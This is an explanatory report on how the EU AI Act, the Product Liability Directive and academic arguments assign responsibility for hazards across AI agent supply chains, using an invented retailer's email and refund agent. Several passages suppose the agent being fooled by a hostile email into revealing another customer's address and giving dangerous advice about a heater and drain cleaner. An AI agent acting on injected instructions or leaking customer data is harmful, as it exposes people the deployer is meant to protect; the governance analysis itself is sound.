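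The last method would need further guidance or careful contracts, because paragraph 4 requires suppliers to help the system's provider, not a regulator. Under this method, the provider would know that somebody had checked a weakness, but might not know what it was.

### Services that join while the system runs

Some suppliers are connected to a system only briefly. Suppose the agent in Dublin spends a few seconds checking applicants' forklift licences on a training body's public website. The training body may not know that a hiring system is using its page. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases. The open-source exemption rarely applies, since free public websites are typically not under an open-source licence.

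Schnurr proposes limiting the duties in paragraph 4 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system's provider concerning that system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier whose conduct showed that it knew of and accepted such a use, for instance by advertising its product for use in hiring.

This is sensible for the website, which could hardly owe duties to every agent that reads it, but the hazard remains after the supplier's duty ends. If the training body starts using "inactive" for drivers waiting for a replacement card, the agent may rank qualified people last. Only the retailer would then have a duty to notice, and it would have no right to be told of the change in advance.

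The same limit would affect the model provider, which has no contract with the retailer. Schnurr notes that the Act's rules on serious incidents do not separately require suppliers to help investigate them, so any such duty has to come from paragraph 4. A company that uses a model over the internet typically cannot access the records kept at the model's end. If paragraph 4 did not bind the model provider, the retailer would depend on the integrator having negotiated access to those records. Schnurr accepts that unequal power and knowledge can prevent a good agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may break down just when an incident makes it most necessary.

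CERRE's members include companies as well as regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft sells AI models and cloud services to other businesses, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of suppliers' duties. The argument about websites holds regardless of who funded it, but the proposal that suppliers in general should be able to exclude high-risk use is more open to question. An organisation of deployers might have asked for something in return.

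### Whether the Act suits agents

The European Commission has taken the view that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover AI agents, while describing its thinking on them as "only preliminary". Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. Several of their objections concern hazards between parts:

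- The attacks that the Act lists for system providers include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, but not prompt injection.
- The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent may already have made a payment that nobody can reverse.
- It requires measures of accuracy, but an open-ended task may have no single correct result.
- Harm can come from agents acting on one another when no single output is harmful. The Code of Practice for model providers acknowledges this, but does not explain what to do about it or whether model providers are responsible.

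The objection about prompt injection is the weakest. According to Schnurr, the Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hostile email fits that description well. Some companies may forget to test for prompt injection because it is not on the list, but the omission probably does not excuse them.

The last objection is harder to answer because it concerns who has the duty. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards to cover agents explicitly, ideally before the high-risk duties apply. They wrote in May, before the postponement became law, so the standards bodies now have more time.

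### Paying for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, deals with who compensates an injured customer. It does not require the customer to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news report. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a component can be intangible, and can be a related service that is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". The integrator would therefore be the manufacturer of the retailer's agent. The language model could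 count as a component, and perhaps the parcel-tracking service could too.

The text also defines "manufacturer's control" to cover cases where the manufacturer carries out, authorises or consents to the integration or supply of a component, including software updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control. An integrator that lets the model provider update the model has probably consented to those updates, so it could be legally in control of a change that none of its staff noticed.

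Suppose the agent tells a customer in Cork that the burning smell from a heater is only dust, and the heater sets fire to the house. If the agent was defective, the customer could claim from the integrator. The model provider would also be liable if a defect in the model had made the agent defective. When several companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the others. If one of the others is a small software supplier, the company that pays may have given up its right to recover from that supplier by contract.

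The integrator is likely to be the easiest party to hold liable for an integration hazard. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. So the integrator could not defend its agent simply by showing that the agent was safe until someone connected it to a mailbox. A component supplier has a better defence if its part was not defective.

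The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover business losses, so the retailer could not use it to recover the refunds it paid because of the closed road.

Making someone pay for harm also doesn't ensure that anyone controls the hazard. The directive may determine who pays for the house in Cork, perhaps years later, but it does not require anyone to register bad advice about heaters or appoint someone to prevent it. The prospect of a claim gives the integrator a reason to look for such hazards, but it could buy insurance instead. And the company that could most easily remove a hazard may have nothing to lose if it remains, like the delivery company, which could end the wrong refunds by adding "arriving tomorrow" to its message.

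The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during testing, and that some politicians again want legislation.

### Voluntary frameworks

Official guidance elsewhere describes how the work is divided but is not binding. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents distinguishes companies that supply tools from those that supply finished agents, whereas Article 25 groups tools, services and components together. In the United States, the standards institute NIST published a profile of generative AI risks in 2024 that lists component integration as a risk. A retailer could use either document to improve its register or draft questions for suppliers, but neither document would oblige a supplier to answer.

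### The retailer's agent under these rules

If the Dublin manager drops the idea of ranking applicants, most of the duties above disappear. The table compares the two uses.

| Rule | Emails and refunds | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People must be told that they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes |
| Model provider must give documents to the integrator | Yes | Yes |
| System's provider must run a risk management process | No | Yes, the retailer, from December 2027 |
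| Integrator must pass on known failure modes | No | Yes, from December 2027, unless it excluded high-risk use |
| System's provider and its suppliers must make written agreements | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product | Yes | Yes, though injury is unlikely |

The duty to tell people about the AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It helps a customer know that an AI wrote the reply, but it does not prevent a wrong refund. The retailer's position is common. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

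Another duty applies whatever the level of risk. Schnurr points out that under EU market surveillance rules, a system's provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the integrator learned of the advice about the heater, it might have to report it. But those rules do not require the integrator to set up a monitoring system, and it might learn of the fire only if the retailer told it.

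None of these rules requires any of the four companies to register the closed road. The retailer's best protection would be in its own contracts. Because it pays both the delivery company and the integrator, it could ask the delivery company for two weeks' notice of any new status message, and ask the integrator to send unfamiliar messages to staff until someone has updated the agent's instructions. A small shop on standard terms may find that neither company will change its contract for one customer.

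## Arguments over who should own these hazards

A small shop on standard terms ends up owning the closed-road hazard because nobody else has to. People who write about AI accountability disagree about whether the shop should own it. Most of them discuss who should answer or pay after harm has occurred. Ownership of a hazard begins before any harm, so arguments about liability only partly apply.

### Four grounds for ownership

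The published arguments rest mainly on control over the cause, knowledge of the hazard, benefit from the system and the cost of prevention.

Blame makes little sense without control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that nobody should be blamed for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently.

A company also can't register a hazard it doesn't know about. But a rule that assigned each hazard to whoever knew about it would reward companies for not looking. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks already stays with individual members of a supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. An argument for assigning ownership based on knowledge therefore has to include what a company could reasonably have found out.

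The argument from benefit is that those who profit from a risky activity should bear its costs. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue makes a related case for applying enterprise liability to AI that causes physical injury. Under enterprise liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if the company was not careless, and covers the cost through its prices. One of Logue's three conditions is that companies can insure against the remaining risk. The proposed law resembles workers' compensation, with fixed payment scales and an official body in place of the courts.

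The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the "cheapest cost avoider" should bear the cost of accidents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines this as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm at the lowest cost.

In the closed-road case, these grounds conflict. The delivery company controls the wording and could change it cheaply, so control and cost both favour making it the owner. But it earns nothing from the agent and does not know that refunds depend on its messages. The retailer benefits from the agent and will eventually notice the losses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This approach leaves out benefit and identifies a clear owner only when those four factors favour the same party.

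### One repair for every customer

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wants duties along the whole chain but thinks model providers bear a particular responsibility. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the organisation's research, Staes-Polet says this is because providers have the resources and technical expertise. The provider would identify the broad ways in which harm could arise, others would work out more specific scenarios, and a deployer might only have to fill in a form.

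A provider can also fix a weakness once for everybody. The forum post *Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues that a central design change spares all users the effort of being constantly careful, which adds up to a huge amount. Faults that aren't fixed spread just as widely. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that applications inherit any bias in the AI service they use. They mention exam-supervision software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition worked badly on some faces, every university that bought the software would have the problem, and none could correct it at the source.

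Whether the provider's fix is the cheapest depends on how many customers need it. Suppose 50,000 businesses use a model, and 5,000 of them let it pay out money. Each of the 5,000 could add its own check on unclear messages for £400, or £2 million in total. The provider could instead spend £1 million training the model to ask a person whenever a message is unclear. But if the retrained model also asks needless questions at the other 45,000 businesses, costing each £30 in staff time, the total rises to £2.35 million, which is more than the separate checks would cost.

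The main objection to making the provider own these hazards is that it lacks context, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about phishing. Cobbe and colleagues write that providers cannot properly account for risks unless they know in advance their customers' many and changing uses. The Cato Institute argues, for example, that a broker using a general-purpose model is far more likely than the model's developer to be good at preventing breaches of securities law, partly because the broker has a compliance team.

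But providers' ignorance results partly from how they sell. Cobbe and colleagues describe services that bill by use, give smaller clients standard contracts, and do little or nothing to check customers' identities or intentions. They suggest monitoring for misuse and the "know your customer" checks common in financial services, but warn that these reveal only one or two steps of the chain. The retailer is two steps from the model provider, which might therefore learn that the retailer uses its model for refunds but would be unlikely to learn that a courier has reworded a message.

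Providers also keep a good deal of control after the sale. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers reserve the right in their contracts to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what happens through its use. This is a strong reason to make them own the hazards their updates create, whoever should own the other hazards.

### The company that joins the parts

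The integrator decides how the parts fit together. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates models, tools and agents, because interactions among agents create new risks there. At the retailer, the integrator built that layer and is the only company that knows the whole design.

Even so, it may not know everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias caused by system prompts, notes that every organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions but see only those. Nobody could check all the instructions for conflicts if, for example, the integrator told the agent to settle complaints quickly, the retailer told it to be careful with money, and the model provider had added general instructions that neither of them could read.

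A more serious objection is that the product keeps changing after the integrator has analysed it. Suppose the integrator finishes its analysis in February, the retailer connects the agent to its loyalty scheme in March, and the model provider releases a new version of the model in April. The analysis no longer describes the system in use, although the integrator has changed nothing.

Cobbe and colleagues add that a chain can differ from run to run, because one service's output may determine which service the software calls next. In their example, one system detects a face in a video and sends it to a separate recognition service, and the result may set off an alert in a third system. It may become clear only afterwards which companies were involved.

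However, the integrator can reduce a hazard without having complete control. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. One engineer's team had removed parts of its tools that made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people. Customers could still build such a system, but they had to train the model themselves. Widder and Nafus recommend asking what a product makes easier or harder, instead of whether its developer has full control.

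An integrator could similarly allow only the connectors it has analysed and test each new model before switching to it. It would lose some customers by restricting connectors, and it can delay a switch only while the provider keeps the old version running.

### The company that sets the permissions

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), an earlier CERRE paper, argues that the deployer of an agent has more operational control than the deployer of other AI systems. The agent's deployer defines its surroundings, goals and limits, and is therefore particularly well placed to adapt permissions and oversight to them. The retailer set the £200 limit and gave the agent access to all its order records, and could reverse either decision within a day.

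The deployer may also have to explain what happened. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for companies that build agents, gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later need to establish which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. A retailer that deployed such an agent could identify the policy and the people, but it would need the integrator's help to identify the model and the data.

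The retailer can't examine the model. Cobbe and colleagues see the same difficulty in EU data protection law. The customer of an AI service is likely to be the "controller", which has most of the legal duties, while the provider may count as a "processor" that merely follows the customer's instructions. But the customer may be a small company with a take-it-or-leave-it contract and no access to the provider's systems.

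They criticised the EU's AI Act on similar grounds while it was still a proposal. They argued that a company using an AI service for a new purpose could become responsible for training and testing that others had done. Because the company could never show that this work met the rules, it might pretend to. The final Act weakens this criticism by requiring the original provider to help such a company, but the criticism still partly applies because providers can opt out.

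*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to examine a related question, whether the developer or the operator should pay when an AI system makes something up and causes harm. In the model, making the operator pay can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

Suppose, for example, that wrong advice from the agent costs the retailer's customers £600 a month in total, and that an employee could prevent all of it by checking replies, at a cost of £900 a month. A retailer that had to compensate its customers would pay them the £600 and skip the checks, but it would check replies if doing so cost £400. De Chiara and colleagues also find that the best rule may change as the technology develops.

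One can reply that a deployer needn't understand a model to limit the damage it does. The retailer cannot predict which emails will fool its agent, but it can remove the agent's access to order records. This reply works well for hazards that depend on permissions but poorly for bad advice, which an agent can still give when all it can do is answer email.

### Shared ownership and many hands

The most accurate view might be that the parties own the hazard together, since each contributes to it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only in use. It calls allocating responsibility for the whole outcome to one company "doctrinally incoherent". Nugteren cites a market crash in which algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.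 Cobbe and colleagues also want accountability spread along the supply chain, but unevenly, because some suppliers barely affect the outcome and each of the others controls only some aspects of it.

The danger is that each party will leave the hazard to the rest. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate the argument. People are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm for which they are to blame. With many hands, it may be that nobody steps forward, because they are genuinely puzzled about who is to blame or because they would rather avoid it. Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels:

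- No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program.
- Different groups of engineers write different parts of it, and some parts come from outside.
- The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- Hardware contributes too, and it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them caused the harm.

Machine learning adds to these difficulties because developers build on models that many people worked on. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

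Interviews suggest that engineers' attitudes are part of the problem. Widder and Nafus spoke to engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects, who consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm but almost always considered dealing with it the job of someone elsewhere in the chain. One compared the work to making equipment for producing pipe that somebody else then used for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, believed that the final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was much closer to the users, but was glad to leave contact with them to program managers.

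Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modular development, in which programmers divide software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the details of the others' work. They argue that this practice, though sensible for writing code, also teaches engineers to treat everything outside their own module, including the people it might harm, as somebody else's concern. Some teams gave contractors the paperwork, including model cards, which document a model's limits for whoever uses it next. Teams could easily hand a hazard register to contractors too.

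Twenty-seven interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. Not everyone disowned responsibility. When a client wanted software to track garment workers' movements, one engineer's team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

Another argument is that AI is not modular enough. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues write in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and other conventional practices that let people identify, isolate and correct faults. Both arguments can be right, because companies divide the work into modules but a model's mistakes do not stay in the module where they started.

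Even a company that wants to share responsibility may not know whom to share it with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its own supply chain. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with in turn. Joint controllers under data protection law must agree how to divide their duties, and Cobbe and colleagues question how companies that may not know of each other could do this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the documentation of these relationships as underdeveloped.

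### One name on each entry

One reply is that the parties can share the work on a hazard while one person owns its register entry, as already happens with the UK Ministry of Defence's hazard logs. For the hostile email, the model provider could be responsible for the model's resistance to attack and the integrator for the restriction on orders, while a named manager at one of the companies owned the entry.

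Naming that manager would not imply blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that an accountable person may not have caused the harm directly. Organisations can choose someone for their position, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay.

The difficulty is that, while the Ministry can give its owner power over a project, a manager at the retailer can't give orders to the model provider. The manager could record that a control was missing and ask for it, but might then have to accept the risk or switch the agent off.

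To strengthen connections between companies, Widder and Nafus suggest that suppliers and customers add what they learn to a model card as it moves along the supply chain, and that customers ask suppliers harder questions and write the answers into contracts. They also consider abandoning modular development. In their example, a team met weekly with community health workers for 19 months, and less often for another six, to produce a patient intake form. A company that sells the same email agent to thousands of shops could not do this with each one.

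Meyers and colleagues would assign responsibility differently before and after release. Before release, they see advantages in giving one party, such as the system's provider, primary responsibility for complying with the rules. This saves several companies from running parallel checks, and the responsible party presumably has strong incentives to make the others cooperate. After release, harm may take forms that nobody expected, and rigid roles can encourage companies to blame one another, so every company should ensure that it and all the others have the information they need to answer for their part and resolve incidents quickly. Regulators and users could expect an answer from any of them.

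They also want a shared database of incidents, like the ones in aviation and computer security, so developers can learn from failures in other companies' systems.

This would help the retailer more before release than afterwards. The delivery company introduced its new message after the agent was in use, so the hazard arose in the period when no single party has primary responsibility. A duty to share information might have led the delivery company to tell the retailer about the wording, if it realised the wording mattered, but somebody would still have had to act on it.

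Meyers and colleagues anticipate some of this, noting that the AI Act does not specify what happens to a company that fails to provide information. They call for clearer enforcement and a way to resolve disputes. They also accept that the law could give certain companies specific duties or make them "central anchors" for cooperation, which would be compatible with having a single named owner after release.

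As with Schnurr's later CERRE paper, the project had support or contributions from companies with a stake in suppliers' duties, in this case Amazon and Microsoft. But Microsoft has also helped to fund Cobbe and Singh's research group, and their paper is much more critical of large providers. The funding is therefore a weak reason to dismiss either argument.

### Three hazards at the retailer

The table applies the four grounds to a hostile email that reveals another customer's address, to errors in the monthly claim for lost parcels, and to a nine-year-old who follows the agent's directions for using drain cleaner. The entries are judgements about an invented business.

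| Ground | Hostile email | Errors in the claim | Child and drain cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the cause | Integrator, then retailer | Integrator | Retailer |
| Knowledge of the hazard | Integrator | Retailer | Divided between model provider and retailer |
| Benefit from the system | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Lowest cost of prevention | Integrator | Integrator or model provider | Probably model provider |

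In the hostile email case, most of the grounds for assigning ownership apply to the integrator. It built the route from incoming mail to order records, and it could restrict that route once for every shop that buys the product. Benefit is a ground for assigning ownership to the retailer, which saves staff time, although the integrator also earns its subscription from the feature.

The forum post *Principles for product liability with application to AI* gives a reason to doubt this answer. It argues that designing a product to defeat malicious users is often inefficient, because users can easily avoid their own malice and an intelligent adversary will adapt to any defence. Only the point about adaptation applies here, because the malice is a stranger's and neither the retailer nor its honest customers can prevent it by behaving well. Adaptation is less of a problem for a restriction in ordinary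 software, which, unlike training, does not depend on how the attacker words the email.

Responsibility for the accumulated errors is harder to assign. The integrator controls how many steps the agent takes and whether anything checks them. The retailer receives the money and can compare the claim with its own records of which parcels arrived. On the earlier figures, the integrator's check achieves most of the benefit of a much better model. A better model would help all the provider's customers, though, so it could be the cheapest remedy per customer even if it were expensive to train. But the provider would decide when to release it, and that may be after the retailer has to send this month's claim.

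Each supplier could also say that its part works as promised. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that developers expect to be right 94% of the time. As long as it reaches that figure, they can call every mistake expected. A model provider that promised 99% accuracy per step could say the same of each error in the claim, although no company had said that the claim as a whole would be wrong 63% of the time.

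The best owner could change as models improve, much as De Chiara and colleagues find for liability. At 99.99% accuracy per step, a 100-step claim would be right 99% of the time without any checks. The integrator's check might no longer be worth its cost, and the retailer could reasonably own the few remaining errors.

The four grounds conflict most in the case of the child. The retailer opened the agent to the public and sells the drain cleaner, so control and benefit are reasons to make it the owner. No company knows that this customer is nine, but the model provider may be able to see that children ask such questions in many products, and the retailer would probably be the first to hear of an injury. The provider could train its model to ask whether an adult is present before explaining how to use a dangerous chemical. That would probably be the cheapest safeguard, unless the extra question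 annoyed enough adults to outweigh the saving.

Logue treats physical injuries differently from negligent financial or legal advice, where the AI's developer or a human adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider. But paying for the child's treatment, like the EU's product liability rules, would not settle who owned the hazard.

It is also unclear who the owner would answer to. Cooper and colleagues observe that a flaw may put a whole group at greater risk while the harm happens to one person. The provider could do more for children in general by changing the model, but the family bought the drain cleaner from the retailer and would expect the retailer to explain.

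FoloToy's bear was an easier case, because a company that makes a talking toy knows that children will use it. Control, knowledge and benefit all favoured making FoloToy the owner of the hazard, even though OpenAI supplied the model. Most of the retailer's customers are adults, so the provider and the retailer each have a plausible reason to leave protecting the child to the other. Requiring one named owner for every entry would force them to choose, but would give them no basis for the choice.
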